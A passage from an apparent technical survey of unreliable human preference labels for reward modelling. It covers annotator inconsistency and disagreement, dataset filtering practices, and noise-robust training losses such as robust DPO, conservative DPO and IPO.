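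The 18.6% is also hard to interpret. According to an appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority verdict. The verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of the annotators instead of from everyone, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Those counts fit 18.6% only if the analysis covered about 91 prompts, or if the percentage adds the two counts together. Removing a random half of the annotators would presumably have changed some close verdicts too, so inconsistency probably caused fewer than 17 of the changes.

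Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators in this way would improve a reward model. Until someone tests that, developers who apply their filter will mainly know that it makes the harm labels stricter.

### Ratings, comparisons and the order of responses

If annotators construct preferences while answering, the format of the question should affect the result. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had some Mechanical Turk workers score single responses from 1 to 7 and others choose between two responses or call them equal. They converted the scores into preferences and found that the two formats gave the same result for only 40.6% of 500 pairs. Given how often each format produced each result, chance alone would give 33% agreement, so Cohen's kappa is 0.11.

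Most of the mismatches involved ties. In 45% of pairs, one format produced a winner and the other a tie, partly because ratings are coarse. The formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs and the same winner in 27.3%.

In this experiment, 13 annotators did the ratings and another 13 did the comparisons, so the mismatch includes ordinary differences between people and isn't a case of annotators contradicting themselves. Bansal and colleagues also checked one annotator's comparisons against the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. The same scoring gives 63.1% agreement between the two formats. On this measure, changing the format caused about as much disagreement as changing the annotator. The format may still have its own effect, since the check between formats pooled three annotators on both sides, which should have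 raised agreement.

Bansal and colleagues then found better evidence that the format matters. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses from the same language model. Human judges then measured the improvement over unselected responses. When the judges compared responses with those of a reference model, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When they rated each response separately, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5.0 for the one trained on ratings. Training on comparisons therefore had a clear advantage when the judges compared responses, but the two reward models did practically the same when the judges rated them.

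An option's position can also affect which one an annotator chooses. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recalls a 1977 experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people judged four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned position as a reason. Wu randomly assigned responses to the left or right, which stops such a habit from favouring a particular response, but the habit still adds noise. To measure it, a developer has to show the same annotator a pair in both orders, because someone who always picks the right-hand response would look consistent in a retest that keeps the original order.

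Ghafouri and colleagues recommend testing both orders and list fatigue and time pressure among the other likely causes of unreliable answers. Their experiments don't measure any of these effects, so the stocking result is a reason to look for them in preference labels, but it doesn't show how large they are.

### Choices that annotators don't remember

Wu tested whether annotators would notice if someone switched their answer. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of responses from Bai and colleagues' dataset. After half of the choices, a new page showed the selected response and asked for a justification, but four times per person it showed the rejected response instead. Participants objected in 18 of 200 cases, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 never objected. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In Johansson and colleagues' original experiments, which used photographs of faces, people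 noticed 13% of the swaps.

One of Wu's participants chose a response that explained the name "morning star" by referring to Venus. The page then showed the other response, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Participants who didn't object had not necessarily changed their minds, though. In 69 of the 200 cases, the justification fitted the response the participant had originally chosen, and in 42 it fitted the swapped one. In another 71, it was too vague to match to either. Nine participants evidently noticed the swap but never objected during the task, since they described it in a questionnaire afterwards.

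Wu argues that labels with so little basis may corrupt the training signal. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because it left the first choice intact, which is what a labelling platform normally records. The justification page also showed only one response, so participants had to compare it with their memory of the other. The results cast more doubt on written explanations than on the choices. Developers who pay annotators to explain their preferences may get reasons that the annotators made up after choosing.

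### Does inattention explain most of it?

Inattention is a simpler explanation for all these findings. If it is correct, developers need clearer instructions and better screening, and have little reason to worry about non-attitudes. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. An annotator who gives 47 points to a response that only repeats the question probably hasn't read it. In the three-day retest, even strong preferences did not hold about a quarter of the time.

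Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and answer unambiguous items consistently, but they give no figures. Their prompt pairs are better evidence. One pair asked harmless questions about where Goldman Sachs executives had studied, and only 5% of annotators rated the two prompts more than 30 points apart. For two other equivalent pairs, about finding software vulnerabilities and about the reactor, the figures were 22% and 24%. Annotators who clicked blindly would have rated the Goldman Sachs prompts erratically too, so blind clicking seems to explain perhaps a fifth of the large differences on the more contentious prompts.

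The average ratings help to explain the rest. The two reactor prompts averaged 80 and 65, so the wording pushed people in a consistent direction. Annotators may have been constructing their judgements from the wording, or the prompts, which one researcher had judged equivalent, may not have been. The two software prompts averaged 48 and 49, so annotators who changed their ratings must have moved in both directions and cancelled each other out. Non-attitudes or misreading could explain this.

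If a few careless people were responsible, inconsistency would also vary a lot from person to person. In a statistical model of the PluriHarms ratings, differences between annotators made up about a tenth of the unexplained variance in the inconsistency ratio, while differences between themes made up about half. Age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost nothing. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a theme that contains both mild and severe prompts will have a high ratio even if everyone rates carefully.

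Inattention and preference construction can also occur together. An annotator who skims a prompt may judge it by its most alarming word, and might rate both versions alike if they read more slowly. Blind clicking clearly doesn't explain all the contradictions, but none of these studies varied how carefully annotators read, so the contribution of hasty reading is unknown.

### Remedies for unstable labels

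Repeating some items is the most direct way to measure how stable the labels are. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between. In the worked budget of 150,000 judgements, a 5% repeat rate would add 7,500 judgements and raise the $469,000 bill by about $23,000. Those repeats would be enough to estimate overall test-retest consistency to within about one percentage point.

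Repeats are much less useful for judging individuals. The recommended minimum is 15 to 20 per annotator, but with 20 repeats, someone whose true consistency is 70% could easily score anywhere from 50% to 90%. On a project like HelpSteer3-Preference, the average annotator doesn't stay long enough for their consistency to be measured.

Repeated answers can also correct slips. If an annotator slips on 20% of judgements, asking three times and taking the majority reduces the error rate to about 10%, provided the slips are independent. This doesn't work for the other causes. The majority of three random answers is still random, and a preference that depends on the wording will be the same each time if the wording is unchanged.

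Rewording the question can reveal those constructed preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest writing equivalent versions of 10–15% of items and estimate that 1,000 such pairs take two to four hours of skilled work. That is 7 to 14 seconds per pair, which seems far too little time to make sure both versions mean exactly the same thing. Giving each version to different annotators requires no additional judgements, but it only detects changes in the average. It would have detected the shift on the reactor prompts but not the shifts on the software prompts, where people's answers moved in both directions. Detecting shifts like these requires showing both versions to the same annotator.

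A tie or no-opinion option lets annotators avoid inventing a preference, but the two options mean different things. "About the same" means the two scores should be close, while the developer should leave out "cannot judge" labels because they give no information about the responses. When ties were allowed, they made up 18% of the usable judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* and 31% of the pooled comparisons collected by Bansal and colleagues. Annotators may also choose a tie to avoid reading closely, which is why the HelpSteer2-Preference team left the option out. A developer could test whether a tie option helps by offering it to half of the annotators and checking whether their remaining preferences are more consistent on a retest than the other half's.

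Giving weak preferences less weight takes little extra work if annotators already record how strongly they feel. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* went further and trained and tested its model on only the strong preferences, keeping 291 of 821 usable judgements. The study's retest doesn't justify discarding so many. If slips are independent and ties are ignored, the retest rates imply that a strong label matches the annotator's usual choice about 85% of the time and a slight one about 71%. In a vote among such labels, a strong preference should count about twice as much as a slight one, and the slight one would still be useful. In HelpSteer2-Preference, weighting by strength gave a small improvement.

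Close pairs also have a large influence on training. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores, 40% of the resulting reward model's preferences changed. Reversing the 30% with the widest gaps changed only 23%. Wrong labels on close pairs are therefore especially harmful, but a developer who drops those pairs also loses the examples from which the model could learn finer distinctions.

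If an annotator changed their mind because they learned that the response they preferred contains an error, the later label is better, and averaging it with the earlier one would make the data worse. The developer can check by asking the annotator which label they stand by and why, though Wu's results are a reason not to rely too heavily on the explanation.

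## When annotators disagree with each other

Two people comparing the same pairs of responses typically agree on 60% to 80% of them. Even experts who take their time disagree. For *GDPval* (2025), a test of models on professional work, experts spent over an hour on each comparison of deliverables from their own occupation, yet agreed only 71% of the time. Three PhD students who labelled 300 pairs of Chinese responses for *TaP* (2025), a method of generating preference data, agreed on almost 80%. Larger groups agree unanimously much less often. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people judged each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the items.

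Many early datasets can't be used to measure agreement between annotators because only one person labeled each item. Bai and colleagues' 2022 dataset and PRISM both have one annotator per prompt, according to a comparison in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). Nvidia's first HelpSteer dataset had one annotator per response. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) raised that to at least three after early tests suggested that agreement was crucial for training.

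Two later studies filled some of the gap. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students relabel 720 of Bai and colleagues' pairs, two students per pair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels behind HelpSteer2 and another dataset, MultiPref, whose creators had released only combined labels.

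| Source | What annotators judged | Annotators | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Pairs, ties allowed | Mechanical Turk workers | One person against the majority of three others, half credit for one-sided ties | 62.7% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Pairs, ties allowed | 33 graduate students | Identical answers | 59% |
| *TaP* | Chinese pairs, ties allowed | 3 PhD students | Agreement rate | Almost 80% |
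| *GDPval* | Professional work | Experts in the occupation | Agreement rate | 71% |
| *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* | Conversation turns | 5 per turn | All five agree | About 25% |
| Zhang and colleagues, on MultiPref | Pairs, ties allowed | 189 people on Prolific | Weighted kappa | 0.268 |
| Zhang and colleagues, on HelpSteer2 | Difference between two ratings | About 1,000 people in the US | Weighted kappa | 0.389 |
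| HelpSteer2-Preference | Pairs, no tie option | Same project as HelpSteer2 | Weighted kappa before and after filtering | 0.489 and 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Pairs, no tie option | Over 6,400 people | Weighted kappa after filtering | 0.890 |

### Why the figures are hard to compare

How researchers count ties can by itself change an agreement rate by 20 points. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) defines agreement as the chance that two randomly selected judges agree on a randomly selected question, and notes that researchers can calculate it with or without ties. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students chose "no preference" in 20% of their answers. They gave identical answers on 59% of pairs, but agreement rises to 81% if a tie counts as compatible with any answer. These figures imply that the students chose the same winner on about 50% of pairs and opposite winners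 on 19%, so agreement is about 72% if researchers leave out every pair with a tie.

Kappa can also be low simply because most answers are the same. Coherence ratings in HelpSteer2 averaged 3.64 out of 4, and their kappa was 0.43 after filtering, compared with 0.79 for helpfulness.

Researchers will find more disputed pairs when more annotators label each pair. If each annotator independently departs from the usual answer on 10% of pairs, three annotators will disagree on 27% of pairs and five on 41%.

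Filtering has the largest effect on measured agreement. Suppose three annotators choose at random among the six options in HelpSteer2-Preference. The dataset's rule keeps only pairs on which all three answers fall within two points of each other, and the remaining random labels would have a weighted kappa of 0.83. Dropping pairs whose average rounds to zero would raise it to 0.86. The real dataset reached 0.843 and 0.878 at the same two stages, so a high kappa after filtering is very weak evidence that annotators agree. The share of pairs that remains is more informative, because random annotators would lose three-quarters of their pairs, while the real ones lost about 30%.

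Wang and colleagues nevertheless cite the filtered kappa of 0.890 as evidence of strong reliability in HelpSteer3-Preference. They attribute it partly to strict recruitment and quality control, but readers cannot tell how much these measures contributed without a kappa for the raw labels.

### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues call a pair diverging if annotators preferred opposite responses, at least one of them strongly. By that definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverge. Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses in 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2's annotators had rated the responses separately, so the researchers inferred their preferences from the ratings and treated a gap of two points or more as a strong preference.

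To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten causes:

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
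| Format | A numbered list or headings to compare two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | A more or less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Rejecting physical discipline for pets or listing acceptable forms | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Declining a garbled sum or trying to interpret it | 4% | 4% |
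| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting the premise that Latinos are privileged | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | Recommending an unsuitable algorithm for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

The percentages add up to about 160% because one pair can have several causes. They are also imprecise, since a cause found in 20 of 100 sampled pairs could easily account for anywhere from 13% to 29% of the disputes in the full dataset.

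Three of the researchers then independently sorted 50 new pairs from each dataset. When only identical sets of causes counted as agreement, their kappa was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. A different measure, which gives credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. The categories are usable, but the researchers often chose different causes for the same disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' errors. Their analysis supports a weaker claim, that people have a plausible reason to differ on most disputed pairs. None of the ten causes is annotator carelessness, and the "errors" category covers mistakes in the responses. If someone misread one of the necklace answers, the resulting disagreement would probably be filed under "length". The researchers also sorted only the disputed pairs, so it isn't clear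 whether large differences in length are less common in pairs annotators agree on.

The rates of divergence also don't establish that taste explains the disagreement, because mistakes alone could produce them. Four annotators with identical preferences would split on 39% of pairs if each made a mistake about 12% of the time, and three would split on 24% if each made a mistake about 9% of the time. Both mistake rates are well below the 20% implied by the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. To show that taste explains the disagreement, researchers would have to retest the same annotators.

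### Changing the annotators and the format

Dsouza and Kovatchev tested whether disagreement comes mainly from the response pairs, the choice of annotators or the format of the question. Their study, for the 2025 CoMeDi workshop, used equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness pairs. Each student annotator rated single responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the same responses in pairs. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

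Ratings and direct comparisons produced similar levels of agreement. When the researchers converted the ratings into preferences, two students gave the same answer on 54% of pairs (kappa 0.38), compared with 59% (kappa 0.40) for direct comparisons. The study therefore gives little support to the common belief that comparisons are more reliable than ratings.

The same student often answered differently when rating than when comparing. A student's ratings and comparisons matched on 60% of pairs, about as often as two different students' comparisons did, although the kappa within a student was somewhat higher at 0.50. Students picked opposite winners in the two formats on 12% of pairs.

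Students also disagreed on different items in different formats. The researchers called an item ambiguous if two students' answers were at least three points apart. The sets of ambiguous items in each format overlapped by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with roughly 0.11 to 0.15 expected by chance. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous for everyone and that the format largely determines which ones people disagree on.

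However, random slips would also produce different disputes each time. The study never repeated the same format with the same students, so it can't separate the effect of the format from ordinary inconsistency. A second round of comparisons in the same format would have shown whether the students disagreed on the same pairs again.

The researchers also used eight small language models as annotators and inferred each model's preference from which response it assigned a higher probability. Most of the model pairs they compared had kappas above 0.8, far higher than the students'. The models disagreed on almost entirely different items from the students, with overlaps below 0.07, so an item that one group of annotators agrees on can divide another.

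### The argument that disagreement is noise

How well a majority vote works depends on what the annotators disagree about. The argument for using one assumes that one response in each pair is better, and that annotators sometimes choose the wrong one but make mistakes independently and without favouring a particular kind of response. If these assumptions hold, the majority will usually find the better response, and a developer can safely discard the dissenting labels as noise.

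One prompt in HelpSteer2 asks for an algorithm to find a generator of a multiplicative group, a problem in number theory. One response wrongly suggests the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers. The question has a right answer, but a majority vote may not identify it. Annotators who don't know number theory will miss the mistake for the same reason, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Most annotators may also prefer the wrong answer if it sounds more confident than the right one. If 60% of potential annotators find the wrong answer convincing, adding more annotators makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

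Better checking is more useful than more votes in these cases. *Skywork-Reward-V2* relabelled pairs whose preferences had already been verified. On objective tasks, people without AI tools matched the verified label 81% of the time, compared with 87% for a language model with human guidance. On the other tasks, the gap was only one percentage point. Undetected errors can do a lot of damage because correctness and helpfulness ratings are closely linked, with a correlation of 0.94 in HelpSteer2.

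The argument fails at the first step on the necklace question, where annotators choose between a 53-word answer and a 356-word one. Someone who wants a quick recommendation may prefer the short answer and someone who wants to think through the options may prefer the long one, and neither has made a mistake. A majority vote shows which length most of the hired annotators prefer. Some votes for long answers may still be errors, for example if an annotator assumes that more text means more care. But once trained annotators have read both answers, there is no reason to think those who chose the less popular length were wrong.

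An average can hide this kind of conflict. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between length ratings and helpfulness was only 0.06. Annotators may not have cared about length, or some may have preferred long answers and others short ones, so that their preferences cancelled out.

When annotators disagree about whether a model should refuse a request, the better response depends on who gets to decide. If the developer has a policy against advice on physically disciplining pets, an annotator who chooses a response giving such advice over one that rejects the idea has made a mistake under that policy. Without a policy, the annotators are expressing different moral views. Those views vary with people's backgrounds, so five annotators with similar upbringings may all agree without providing five independent pieces of evidence, and hiring annotators from somewhere else could reverse the majority.

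The noise argument therefore applies best to slips and misreadings, which are also the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues' categories don't identify.

### Dropping contested pairs

Labels look much more consistent when developers drop contested pairs. When Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the ambiguous 13% of their comparisons, the weighted kappa rose from 0.43 to 0.72. Nvidia's teams follow the same practice but acknowledge that it is imperfect. Wang and colleagues wrote of HelpSteer2 that large differences between annotators' ratings may come from inherent subjectivity as well as misunderstanding, and they set their limit on those differences at two points to balance noise against the amount of data kept. The final dataset excludes about half of the annotations they collected.

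There is less evidence that dropping these pairs improves a reward model. A model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on RewardBench, compared with 66.1% for the same base model trained on the original HelpSteer. But HelpSteer2's responses were also more varied, about three times as long, and written by stronger models, so the comparison doesn't show that filtering caused the gain. RewardBench consists of pairs with a designated winner, such as a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem, so it doesn't measure whether a reward model has become worse at handling questions on which people reasonably differ.

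The filter also removes minority answers from the pairs it keeps. HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference keep only the three closest answers for each pair, on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. At least three of any five answers must favor the same response, and those three can't be more than two points apart, so a pair with five valid answers always passes the test for large disagreements. If three annotators strongly prefer the first response and two strongly prefer the second, the dataset records a strong preference for the first and drops the two dissenting answers, which makes the pair look unanimous.

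Removing annotators can have a similar effect. During the HelpSteer2 project, the vendor removed the work of people who it considered untrustworthy or who consistently had low agreement with others. This filters out careless annotators, but it would also filter out someone who reliably prefers short answers in a group that prefers long ones. Having annotators label the same items again could distinguish the two cases.

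Some datasets lack disputes about safety because they lack the prompts that would cause them. HelpSteer2's guidelines told annotators to flag unsafe content, and disputes about safety or about two kinds of refusal made up 0% of its diverging pairs. In MultiPref, they appeared in 16% and 20%. HelpSteer3-Preference excluded potentially unsafe prompts. A reward model trained on either HelpSteer2 or HelpSteer3-Preference, both from Nvidia, learns little about when to refuse, so its developer needs other data to teach it that.

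Labels can also fail to record a disagreement because the two responses are too alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who chose between responses written to reflect different values. Preferences varied widely within every country, so hiring annotators from a single country would not avoid disagreement. But when a language model produced sets of four ordinary responses, on average only 15% of the sets contained one that reflected traditional values. Annotators who would have preferred such a response usually could not choose one. Asking the model for four responses with diverse values raised the share to 60%.

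Nobody seems to have measured whose preferences filtering removes most often. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) cites earlier work showing that majority voting can erase important differences between annotators, but that work covered subjective labelling tasks in general. Zhang, Milli and colleagues have since released a dataset with individual labels from at least ten annotators for each of 2,582 prompts. Researchers could apply Nvidia's filter to it and check whether the discarded labels come disproportionately from particular countries, age groups or sexes. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends that all preference datasets include individual labels, which would let others repeat the test.

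Dropping a contested pair makes sense if the developer has reason to think the labels are mistakes and can't afford to check them. Otherwise, keeping the pair and marking it as contested preserves more information. Dropping it doesn't teach the reward model that people disagree, and the standard reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested preferred one response about as strongly on contested pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed.

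### What clearer instructions can settle

Clearer instructions reduce disagreement when annotators want the same thing but understand the question differently. In HelpSteer2, some annotators didn't know whether to consider earlier turns when rating coherence, or how to judge helpfulness when the prompt was unclear. After the researchers clarified these cases and made other improvements, kappa rose from 0.465 to 0.706 for helpfulness and from 0.169 to 0.387 for coherence. Those improvements included discarding outlying answers and unreliable annotators, so the clarifications may account for only a small part of the increase.

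A rough comparison suggests that detailed instructions have limited effect. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students, who were given no definition of quality, reached a weighted kappa of 0.43 on raw comparisons. HelpSteer2-Preference's annotators had detailed guidelines and reached 0.489. However, the studies used different pairs and answer scales. A proper test would randomly assign two sets of instructions to annotators judging the same pairs.

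Other instructions produce agreement by telling annotators what to prefer. Wang and colleagues asked HelpSteer3-Preference's annotators to penalise responses in the wrong language, a preference almost any user would share. They also asked whether code had enough comments and followed established styles, so an experienced programmer who prefers code with hardly any comments would be expected to mark it down. Similarly, a rule to choose the shorter of two correct answers could produce complete agreement on the necklace question without changing how long an answer anyone wants.

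A developer can reasonably make such choices. A product needs a consistent style, and for refusals a clear policy may be better than the average moral view of whoever was hired. But the labels then show how well annotators applied the policy, so the developer shouldn't present them as evidence of what users prefer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* avoided this problem by asking participants for their overall preference without suggesting that more personalised responses were better.

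Vendors may influence how annotators label without any written rule. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI's annotators tended to call one response clearly better, while Translated's annotators, who handled languages other than English, more often reported slight preferences. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its annotators to make stronger judgements, although the prompts in other languages may also have been easier, leaving smaller differences between responses.

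A developer can check an instruction's effect by asking some annotators to apply it and then say which response they would want for themselves. If the two answers usually match, the instruction has probably cleared up a misunderstanding. If they often differ, it has replaced the annotators' preferences with the developer's.

Even very specific criteria don't guarantee agreement. In *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), three PhD students judged pairs of texts, images, videos and other material against a written criterion for each comparison. The researchers discarded 23% of the items because the criteria were invalid, then another 15% because the students' preferences conflicted.

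## Random labelling errors and how training can correct for them

Suppose one response in a pair is better, and all annotators would say so on careful reflection, but they sometimes record the other one by mistake. A developer can pay for more labels on each pair, change the training loss to allow for mistakes, or try to find and remove the wrong labels. How much these methods help depends on how often annotators are wrong, which a developer can estimate from how often they agree with each other.

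### From agreement to accuracy

Let $p$ be the probability that an annotator picks the better response. Assume that it is the same for everyone and that annotators make their mistakes independently. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate $A$ is

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

An agreement rate of 63%, about what Bansal and colleagues found on Mechanical Turk, implies an accuracy of (1 + √0.26) / 2, or 75.5%. Each annotator is therefore wrong on only 24.5% of pairs, even though annotators disagree on 37%.

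A majority vote of three is right when at least two are right, which has a probability of $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$, or 84.9%.

| Agreement rate | Accuracy of one annotator | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 71.2% | 79.9% | 85.3% |
| 63% | 75.5% | 84.9% | 90.2% |
| 71% | 82.4% | 91.8% | 95.9% |
| 80% | 88.7% | 96.5% | 98.8% |

The other rows use the agreement rates of Dsouza and Kovatchev's students, the experts in *GDPval*, and the PhD students in *TaP*. The formula counts every disagreement as a mistake, so it underestimates these annotators' accuracy if some of them disagreed because they preferred different responses.

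Using three annotators per pair instead of one triples the cost. If annotators agree 63% of the time, taking the majority vote of three lowers the error rate from 24.5% to 15.1%. The vote helps less if annotators tend to make the same mistakes.

### What random errors do to the scores

The simplest model of random errors has a single parameter, the flip rate ε, which is the probability that an annotator records the opposite of the correct label. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use this model to work out how errors affect training. If careful annotators would prefer a response with probability $P$, the recorded labels favour it with probability

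$$\tilde{P} = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)P$$

$P$ can be anywhere between 0 and 1 because the Bradley–Terry model already allows for some careful annotators choosing the lower-scoring response. Random label flips are in addition to those choices.

At a flip rate of 0.2, a 95% preference appears as 77% in the data, and no preference can appear stronger than 80%. A reward model fitted to these labels therefore learns score gaps that are too small, about 1.2 points where the true gap is 3 and 0.6 where it is 1. It still ranks the responses correctly, because the better one receives more than half of the labels as long as the flip rate is below 0.5.

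With unlimited data, random errors would shrink the scores without changing the ranking. But many datasets have only one label per pair, and a large model can memorise the wrong labels instead of averaging them out.

### The corrected loss

Write $L(y_w, y_l)$ for the ordinary loss when the label says that $y_w$ beats $y_l$, and $L(y_l, y_w)$ for the loss when it says the opposite. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues wanted a corrected loss $\hat{L}$ whose average over the annotators' possible errors equals the ordinary loss on the correct label. This has to hold whichever response is better:

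$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat{L}(y_w,y_l) + \varepsilon\,\hat{L}(y_l,y_w) = L(y_w,y_l)$$

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat{L}(y_l,y_w) + \varepsilon\,\hat{L}(y_w,y_l) = L(y_l,y_w)$$

Multiplying the first equation by $1-\varepsilon$ and the second by $\varepsilon$, then subtracting, eliminates $\hat{L}(y_l,y_w)$. The remaining term is multiplied by $(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2$, which equals $1-2\varepsilon$, so

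$$\hat{L}(y_w,y_l) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_w,y_l) - \varepsilon\,L(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

When $L$ is the DPO loss, this formula gives robust DPO. The same formula corrects the loss of a reward model. Statisticians had already studied this kind of correction for mislabelled classification data. It transfers easily to preference labels because fitting a Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward is a form of logistic regression, as Liu and colleagues explain.

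In the earlier example about the South African president, the model scores the Ramaphosa answer one point higher than the Zuma answer, so the ordinary loss is 0.31 if the annotator recorded Ramaphosa and 1.31 if they recorded Zuma. At a flip rate of 0.2, the corrected loss is (0.8 × 0.31 − 0.2 × 1.31) / 0.6 = −0.02 for Ramaphosa and (0.8 × 1.31 − 0.2 × 0.31) / 0.6 = 1.65 for Zuma. If Ramaphosa is the correct label, annotators record it 80% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss for the correct label.

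The average is right, but individual losses vary more. If $\Delta$ is the score gap between the two responses, the two ordinary losses always differ by exactly $\Delta$, and the variance of the corrected loss is

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}\,\Delta^2$$

This comes to 0.44 Δ² at a flip rate of 0.2, 6 Δ² at 0.4 and about 25 Δ² at 0.45. As the flip rate approaches one half, the labels contain almost no information about which response is better, and the correction magnifies the errors along with the little information that remains. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove, for a simplified class of models, that training on noisy labels takes roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels as training on clean ones, which is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 0.2 and 25 times as many at 0.4.

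That result also bears on whether to buy more labels per pair or more pairs. Under the flip model, $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ equals $2A-1$, which is also Cohen's kappa when annotators choose each side half the time. At 63% agreement it is 0.26, so a single label is worth about a quarter of a clean one. The worked budget of $469,000 buys either 150,000 single labels, worth about 39,000 clean ones, or 50,000 three-label majority votes, worth about 24,000. Single labels are the better purchase at any flip rate, provided the developer can generate enough different pairs and uses a suitable loss. The developer still needs repeated labels on a sample of pairs, to estimate the flip rate, and on test sets, where every wrong label distorts the result.

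The correction has a weakness that does not show up in the averages. For any one recorded label, the corrected loss falls without limit as the gap widens, because of the term it subtracts. A model large enough to treat every pair separately could therefore widen the gaps on wrong labels as much as those on correct ones. The errors cancel out only if the model learns patterns that many pairs share.

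### Label smoothing and IPO

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in a 2023 note, adds the reversed loss where robust DPO subtracts it:

$$L_{\text{cons}}(y_w,y_l) = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_w,y_l) + \varepsilon\,L(y_l,y_w)$$

Conservative DPO is a form of label smoothing, in which the developer treats each label as probably right instead of certainly right. The ordinary DPO loss on a single label always falls as the gap between the model's scores for the chosen and rejected responses widens. At a flip rate of 0.2, the conservative loss is lowest when the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 80%, which is a gap of 1.39, and it rises if the gap widens further. This limits how far the model can memorise a wrong label.

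Conservative DPO doesn't remove the effect of labelling errors on the average loss. If careful annotators would all choose the same response but a fifth of the recorded labels are wrong, ordinary training converges on a probability of 80% for that response. Conservative DPO's label smoothing lowers this to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, further from the correct 100%. On the Ramaphosa pair, the conservative loss is 0.51 for the correct label and 1.11 for the wrong one. It averages 0.63 at this error rate, whereas the ordinary loss with the correct label is 0.31.

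Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, doesn't use a flip rate. Its loss is $(\Delta - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$, where $\Delta$ is now the gap in favour of the recorded choice. The loss is lowest when that gap is half a point, however clear the preference. On the Ramaphosa pair, where the gap is already a full point, a correct label produces a loss of 0.25 and pulls the two scores closer together. A wrong label produces a loss of 2.25 and pulls them together three times as hard. Reversing a fifth of the labels reduces the best average gap on a clear-cut pair from 0.5 to 0.3, so with IPO, too, label errors shrink the gap between the scores without changing their order. One advantage of IPO is that it doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry formula.

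### The 2026 unbiased losses

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, keep the flip model but correct the model's prediction instead of its loss. The reward model or language model predicts what careful annotators would choose. The flip formula then converts that into a prediction about the recorded labels, and training compares it with the data. Leaving out a constant, the loss is

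$$L_{\text{unb}}(\Delta) = -\log \frac{e^{\Delta} + a}{e^{\Delta} + 1}, \qquad a = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

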